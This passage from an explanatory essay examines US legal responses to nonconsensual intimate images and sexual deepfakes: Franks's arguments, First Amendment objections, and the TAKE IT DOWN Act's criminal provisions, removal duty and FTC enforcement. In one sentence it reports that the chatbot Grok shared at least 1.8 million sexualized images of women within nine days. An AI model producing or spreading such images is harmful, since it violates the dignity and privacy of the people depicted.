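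The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative made the privacy argument more forcefully in its 2020 brief in the Minnesota case, noting that the US Supreme Court had never struck down a privacy law that restricted purely private speech. But the brief also said that most privacy laws have never faced a serious First Amendment challenge, so the lack of such a ruling is weak evidence that these laws are constitutional.

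Bennett had predicted that lower courts would have to strike such laws down. The state high courts upheld them, although most applied the strict scrutiny he had called for. Protecting privacy generally did not exempt the laws from that test, but the courts accepted it as the compelling interest needed to pass.

### What a fake reveals

A deepfake may not violate that privacy interest. Suppose a student runs a classmate's vacation photograph through an app and sends friends the resulting fake nude. He has revealed nothing about her body, because the app invented the one in the image. The comparison with medical records fails too, since a forged record discloses no diagnosis. The model law may not cover him either, because it applies to an image of an identifiable person "whose intimate parts are exposed", and the fake does not show her own.

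The Supreme Court has come close to addressing this problem only where children are involved. In 2002 it struck down the ban on computer-generated child pornography but left in place a separate, unchallenged provision on altered pictures of real children. It remarked that such pictures involve the interests of real children, but it has made no comparable remark about adults.

Franks tried to describe the harm in *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* (2019), a short essay written with Ari Ezra Waldman, then a professor at New York Law School. They challenged three common arguments for tolerating harmful speech: that truth wins in open debate, that the best answer to bad speech is more speech, and that censorship ends up hurting minorities.

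They answered the first by arguing that deepfakes are deliberate deception and that corrections often fail, because people who hear a false claim repeatedly tend to remember it as true. This is their weakest argument about pornography. If the student labels his picture a fake, he deceives nobody, so a law based on deception would not punish him, even though his classmate may be just as humiliated.

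Franks and Waldman's second argument fits the student's case better. They wrote that a sexual deepfake is "unanswerable" because it is not an idea that a better idea can defeat. Even if the classmate says the picture is fake and everyone believes her, they have still seen it. Franks and Waldman compared this with publishing someone's home address or sexual orientation, but those are true facts, so the comparison relies on the privacy theory, which doesn't fit a fake. Their stronger claim is that fake pornography turns people into "objects of sexual entertainment against their will", which is true of the student's picture whether or not anyone believes it is real.

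A defender of the student could cite *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which the Supreme Court protected a parody that had the preacher Jerry Falwell describe drunken sex with his mother. Nobody could reasonably take it as fact. But Falwell was a public figure ridiculed in words, whereas the classmate is a private person, and a realistic picture of her naked makes no point.

Franks and Waldman answered the third by repeating Franks's point that abuse silences its targets and adding that deepfakes turn women's own photographs against them. They accused civil libertarians of "kneejerk resistance to regulation" and said that failing to act "means siding with the oppressor". However, they cited as evidence of the civil libertarian position on deepfakes a 2018 book by Nadine Strossen on hate speech and an article about the ACLU that Strossen co-wrote in 1989, decades before deepfakes existed.

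### New wording and its exceptions

Franks has since treated fakes as a separate offense. In the 2025 podcast with DiResta and colleagues, she said deepfakes are "a slightly different matter" and need different phrasing. She prefers the term "sexually explicit digital forgery", partly because "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who helped create the problem. According to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Unless You Live in One of Five States*, two NYU law students helped CCRI develop options for deepfake legislation in 2022 and 2023.

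On its website, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative defines synthetic intimate images as material manipulated with machine learning so that a person appears "nude, partially nude, or engaged in sexual conduct". Legislators would have to make this more precise. "Partially nude" might include a fake picture of a senator in swimming trunks, and Franks warns against that kind of breadth for real photographs. The definition would also exclude a fake made by hand in an image editor.

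The TAKE IT DOWN Act is more carefully drafted. It covers fakes made by any technical means, but only if a reasonable person could not tell them from an authentic picture, and it excludes matters of public concern. Reason raised concerns about people who message friends a sexual AI image featuring a Smurf, but a reasonable person probably wouldn't mistake that for a photograph. It is less clear whether the Act covers the student's labeled fake, because the picture looks real and the Act does not specify whether a caption counts.

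Franks called the criminal part of the Act "pretty good" but objected to one exception, calling it a "terrible loophole". In the text published by GovInfo, the exception covers a person who publishes an intimate depiction "of himself or herself". Congress presumably meant to protect people who post their own nude selfies, but a man who posts a video of himself having sex with his girlfriend has also published a depiction of himself. Franks said that CCRI repeatedly raised this problem with the bill's sponsors, who left the exception in.

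The exception also applies to digital forgeries, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a man might try to escape liability by adding himself to a fake. A judge could avoid these results by limiting the exception to pictures of the publisher alone. But the text doesn't require that reading, and courts usually resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

Another ambiguity could leave people who work in pornography unprotected. The Act does not apply if the person in the image voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the phrase might refer to the body parts shown instead of the particular image. On that reading, a performer who had ever sold nude pictures would have no protection if someone published a private one.

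### Whether existing law is enough

In 2024, WIRED reported that the ACLU considered existing law mostly sufficient to address sexual deepfakes. Franks replied that prosecutions had not increased as the abuse grew.

In 2018, soon after face-swapped pornography appeared online, EFF had taken a view similar to the ACLU's. David Greene, one of its lawyers, argued that victims could already use laws on extortion, harassment and defamation, as well as "false light", a civil claim against people who portray someone in a misleading and offensive way. False light fits a convincing fake better than the privacy laws do, but it is much less useful against one labeled as fake. A victim also has to find the culprit and pay a lawyer. Harassment laws may not cover a single post, which is what police told one woman described in Citron and Franks's article.

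Franks's reply shows that the old laws were not stopping the abuse, but not that new ones would. The NYU Engelberg Center found that prosecutors and victims had made little use of the early state deepfake statutes, including those aimed at pornography. If police lack the time or skill to trace anonymous posters, creating another offense will not help much.

State legislators have largely sided with Franks, and many of the offenses that the ACLU considered mostly unnecessary are now law. WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, a table of state laws, lists recent measures from California, Colorado and Delaware on intimate or synthetic images, and an Idaho revision dated July 2026.

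Opposition to criminalizing sexual deepfakes has also become less common. When the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the Senate, the civil liberties groups that Williams described focused their objections on the duty to remove images. Franks recalled that resistance to earlier deepfake bills had come mostly from Republicans, who suspected the bills were an attempt to crack down on misinformation.

Political fakes raise that concern more directly. FIRE has criticized a bill on digital replicas, meaning realistic imitations of a person's voice or likeness, because its news exception might force editors to have a lawyer review every story about a political deepfake. That is a good reason to be careful with a law that covers any imitation of a politician, but a much weaker objection to one limited to realistic sexual images, since a news story can nearly always describe those without showing them.

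### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In 2026 Minnesota banned nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Franks's model law and the federal offense apply only when someone discloses an image or threatens to. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself violates neither, but a ban on the tool could stop him from making it.

That makes the harm harder to identify. He has deceived nobody, and a colleague who never learns of the picture will not withdraw from public life because of it. The remaining claim is that he has used her as sexual entertainment against her will, and no US Supreme Court decision settles whether that is enough.

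xAI, the artificial intelligence company founded by Elon Musk, sued to block the Minnesota law. A federal judge refused to grant an injunction, and the company appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state.

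## Whether websites must remove images on request

Convicting the person who posted an image does not take it off the internet, and Section 230 let most websites ignore a victim's request to remove it. In 2013 Franks thought a federal criminal law would change that.

### The 2013 exchange

That fall Franks told U.S. News about her plans for a federal bill. The law professor Josh Blackman (2013) quoted her remarks at length in *Federal "Revenge Porn" Legislation in the Works*. Once there was a federal crime, she said, "potentially Google, any website, Verizon" might face liability. She hoped this would lead to a removal system like the one for copyright, in which a victim could notify every company that was helping to show her picture, even inadvertently.

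She presumably reasoned that a company that leaves a picture up after a complaint can no longer say it didn't know about it. Matt Zimmerman, then a senior lawyer at EFF, called going after intermediaries "a really bad idea". He predicted that companies would delete material whenever anyone complained, to save time and reduce their liability, and would end up deciding what people could post, "even if it isn't illegal".

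Franks replied that neither EFF nor the ACLU had opposed any specific law she had drafted, and that she had sent both her drafts. This didn't answer Zimmerman's prediction. The technology blog Techdirt quoted Scott Greenfield's account that Franks had only emailed an EFF employee who was not a lawyer and never wrote back.

Techdirt accused Franks of "looking to do some serious damage to free speech". It also published a harsher claim, apparently Greenfield's, that she "and her ilk" were happy to destroy free speech on the internet. It unfairly treated her mention of child pornography as a trick for smearing opponents. She had correctly cited it as an example of a federal crime for which Section 230 gives websites no protection.

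Franks had been no kinder to her critics. She had written that some were "threatened sexists" who might "cynically invoke the First Amendment" but were really hostile to anything that made it harder to treat women as second-class citizens. Techdirt concluded that she would call any opponent a misogynist. In Bennett and Bennett's *Six Ways to Screw Up Your Persuasive Writing*, Mark Bennett read her as saying that her critics were either ignorant or sexist. His reading is closer to her words than Techdirt's, because she contrasted the sexists with people who were merely confused and left little room for an informed critic acting in good faith. But Bennett also quoted, with evident approval, another lawyer who told Franks to "leave the legal work to the big boys and girls".

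The following year Techdirt's editor, Mike Masnick, wrote in *Federal Revenge Porn Bill Will Look To Criminalize Websites* that Franks had "flat out admitted" wanting to undermine Section 230. But he was quoting her remark about Google and Verizon, which describes a liability that Section 230 has always allowed, as he acknowledged. He was more persuasive about abuse, giving the example of Ranaan Katz, a businessman who had used copyright law against a blogger and Google over a photograph he found unflattering. If people misuse copyright notices to hide embarrassing pictures, they will probably misuse a removal system for intimate images too.

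### The procedure in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The removal duty applies to websites, apps and online services that are open to the public and mainly host what their users post. It also applies to sites that regularly distribute NCII. Internet and email providers are exempt, as the law firm Finnegan explains, and so are sites that mostly choose their own content, such as a newspaper's website.

Only the person in the image, or someone authorized to act for that person, may ask for its removal. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image.

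The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". Orrick, also a law firm, considers it unclear whether a platform must delete only the copies it already knows about or scan everything its users have posted. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, has encouraged platforms to share hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let software recognize an identical file. The Record reported that the agency wants hashes of adults' images to go to StopNCII.org, a nonprofit service, so that other platforms can block the same file. Such a hash would have helped Holly Jacobs, whose pictures reappeared soon after she got them taken down.

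A platform that breaks these rules risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The victim can complain to the FTC, but this part of the Act gives her no right to sue. If the platform removes a lawful picture in good faith, because the circumstances made it look unlawful, the Act protects it from lawsuits over the removal.

Copyright law gives the person who posted the material several safeguards that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, anyone who sends a notice for a copyright owner must swear, under penalty of perjury, that they have the owner's authority. A person who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe damages. The person who posted the material can also send a counter-notice, and the site then normally restores the material within 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

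Some of the safeguards in copyright's takedown rules would be risky to copy. If a vengeful former boyfriend could restore a video by sending a counter-notice, his victim would have about two weeks to find a lawyer and sue. A penalty for knowingly false complaints would put honest victims at much less risk.

### A false complaint about a news photograph

Suppose a newspaper posts a photograph on a social network. It shows a woman marching topless in a protest, with her face visible. Publishing it is not a crime, because she exposed herself voluntarily in public and the protest is a matter of public concern. A man who dislikes the protest fills in the network's removal form. He claims to represent the woman, pastes in the link, signs his name and states that the picture is nonconsensual.

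The American Action Forum's *Take It Down Act Addressing Free Speech and Privacy Concerns* notes that the Act has few other safeguards against false requests. A moderator at the network can see that the woman is topless but not whether she agreed to the picture or hired the man. He could ask for proof, but if the request turns out to be genuine, the network may have missed the deadline and could owe a penalty. If he deletes the picture, the network loses one post, and the newspaper would probably lose any lawsuit over the deletion.

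So he will probably delete it. The Act doesn't require the network to tell the newspaper why, or to hear an appeal, and it sets no penalty for the man's lie. Under copyright law, the same lie about his authority would be perjury, and the newspaper could demand that the network restore the picture.

The woman herself might make the complaint, because she has a new job and regrets the picture. She could truthfully say that she never consented to its publication. Reason quoted an objection that the removal system lacks the criminal offense's exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern. On a literal reading, then, the network must delete a photograph that the newspaper may lawfully publish. Punishing false complaints would not fix this, because her complaint is true. Congress would have to add the missing exceptions, or a court would have to read them into the Act.

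EFF's own example is less convincing. EFF warned that the Act could silence satire such as a deepfake of President Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet, which someone had shown on monitors at a federal agency. But the Act's definition of an intimate image essentially requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so a platform could refuse to remove the video. A cautious platform might still remove it without checking whether it meets the definition.

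### Agreement and disagreement in 2025

When the House passed the Act in April 2025, CCRI called the removal duty "highly susceptible to misuse" and likely to be "counter-productive for victims". *A "Victory for Survivors" or "Bittersweet News"* (Williams, 2025) reports that Franks called the news "bittersweet". The Act's criminal provisions used much of the language she had first drafted in 2013, but she called the removal duty a "poison pill".

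She explained why on the podcast with DiResta and colleagues. She expected a "torrent of bad faith complaints", which would leave moderators less time for real victims. She also thought the wording might not cover deepfakes at all, because its definition of an intimate image came from an earlier civil statute about authentic images. She said the duty would give victims false hope and was so broad and vague that it was probably unconstitutional. She hoped technology companies would ask a court to block it.

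Franks also distrusted the FTC. Trump had moved to fire its Democratic commissioners, and she believed its chairman wanted to pursue companies the president disliked. She doubted that X had anything to fear while its owner, Musk, was working for the administration. Trump had told Congress that he would use the bill himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". The Act also lets the FTC pursue nonprofits, which are normally outside its authority, but Franks could not think of a nonprofit that was among the worst distributors of intimate images.

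EFF had made several of the same objections in February 2025, warning that small services could not check a claim within 48 hours and that automated filters often flag lawful material. It also complained that the bill lacked even copyright law's safeguard against abuse. Masnick, who had attacked Franks's federal bill in 2014, now cited CCRI's refusal to support the Act as evidence of how bad the Act was.

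They still disagreed about much else. EFF wanted Congress to enforce and improve existing laws, while Franks wanted the new federal crime. EFF also warned that encrypted services, which cannot see what their users send or store, might abandon encryption to comply. Kauer's complaint on FIRE's website about vague wording concerned the criminal offense, the part Franks mostly liked.

Becca Branum, a civil libertarian at the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, was more open to requiring removal than Franks was. She said on the podcast that she had wanted to support a removal duty and that Congress could have written a constitutional one. Franks said Congress should "just get rid of the takedown provision" and reform Section 230 instead. Zimmerman's warning would apply to that plan too. If victims could sue a website over its users' posts, the website would have a strong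 reason to delete anything that might lead to a lawsuit.

Supporters of the Act replied that victims needed help immediately. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who had found deepfakes of herself online, told Williams that young women "couldn't wait another moment". Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said on the podcast that many victims want the picture removed and don't want a court case. He expected the duty to make smaller sites remove images, as well as the big platforms. He also suggested that stricter requirements for complaints might discourage people from reporting. That is a fair answer to Franks's complaint about perjury, since a frightened victim may not know that the penalty applies only to people who lie.

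But urgency doesn't explain why the Act has no protection against false reports. Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed an amendment to add some, but it failed. He and other Democrats who had proposed changes voted for the bill anyway.

### How Franks's position changed

In 2013 Franks hoped for a removal system. Speier's 2016 bill didn't include one, and it exempted internet providers unless they promoted or solicited the images, as the lawyer Eric Sinrod explained at the time. By 2025 Franks was praising earlier bills like it for not requiring websites to remove images.

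She doesn't seem to have explained the change, but her comparison with copyright law accounts for some of it. She had asked for a system "similar" to copyright's, and Congress passed one without copyright's penalties for lying, so she could oppose it without contradicting herself. However, she also told DiResta that setting deadlines and deciding who must sign was "kind of an exercise in futility", an objection that would apply to a carefully drafted system too. She had come to hold a view close to Zimmerman's on the danger of indiscriminate removal.

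### Since May 2026

The duty to remove images took effect on May 19, 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore their requests, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already written to more than a dozen companies, including X, about their obligations. Franks had hoped the industry would sue, but Meta, Microsoft, Google, TikTok and Snap had supported the bill. Feiner (2026) reports in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* that Meta said it had been complying for months.

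The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because the companies appeared to give victims no way to request removal. The letters are some evidence against Franks's fear that the agency would ignore the worst offenders. But the FTC wrote in its template that the letter is not a formal finding of a violation, and a company could comply by adding a removal form while continuing to sell fake nudes.

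Musk's companies are a better test of whether the agency will act against the president's allies. Feiner cites a New York Times analysis which found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Some of the images may not be explicit enough for the Act to apply.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigned for the Act, is happier with the law's enforcement. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* reports the first seizures of website domains under the Act. The Justice Department counted one conviction in the first year, of an Ohio man who had made sexual deepfakes to harass people. The conviction, and probably the seizures, came under the criminal part of the Act, so they are not evidence that the removal duty works.

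Franks doubts whether the removal requirement covers deepfakes. The FTC has said that platforms must remove them as well as authentic images, in advice to victims that the Hays Post (2026), a Kansas news site, republished in September. A court could still adopt Franks's narrower reading.

Franks was no more hopeful when Feiner interviewed her in May. She suspected that the big platforms had accepted the law because they knew the government would never use it against them. In the worst case, she said, the law would be "a paper tiger against the companies that are doing the worst" and a weapon against unpopular ones. She named Wikipedia, a nonprofit site, as a possible target. She also feared that the FTC would use the law against educational material for children who are exploring their gender identity or sexual orientation. Even if a court ruled that the law didn't cover such material, she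 said, platforms would already have learned that hosting it could bring FTC action.

It will be hard to check whether she is right, because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish the requests they receive. Outsiders learned about the misuse of copyright notices partly through Lumen, a public database of removal requests that companies contribute to voluntarily. According to DiResta, X stopped contributing after an article based on the database showed that X was removing posts at the Indian government's request. At the end of 2025, EFF promised to press platforms to disclose what they remove under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

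Branum worried more that Congress would extend the same model to material harder to identify than NCII. The Senate Judiciary Committee has since approved a bill that would let people report AI deepfakes for removal, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. A few senators raised First Amendment concerns but expected to resolve them before the full Senate voted.
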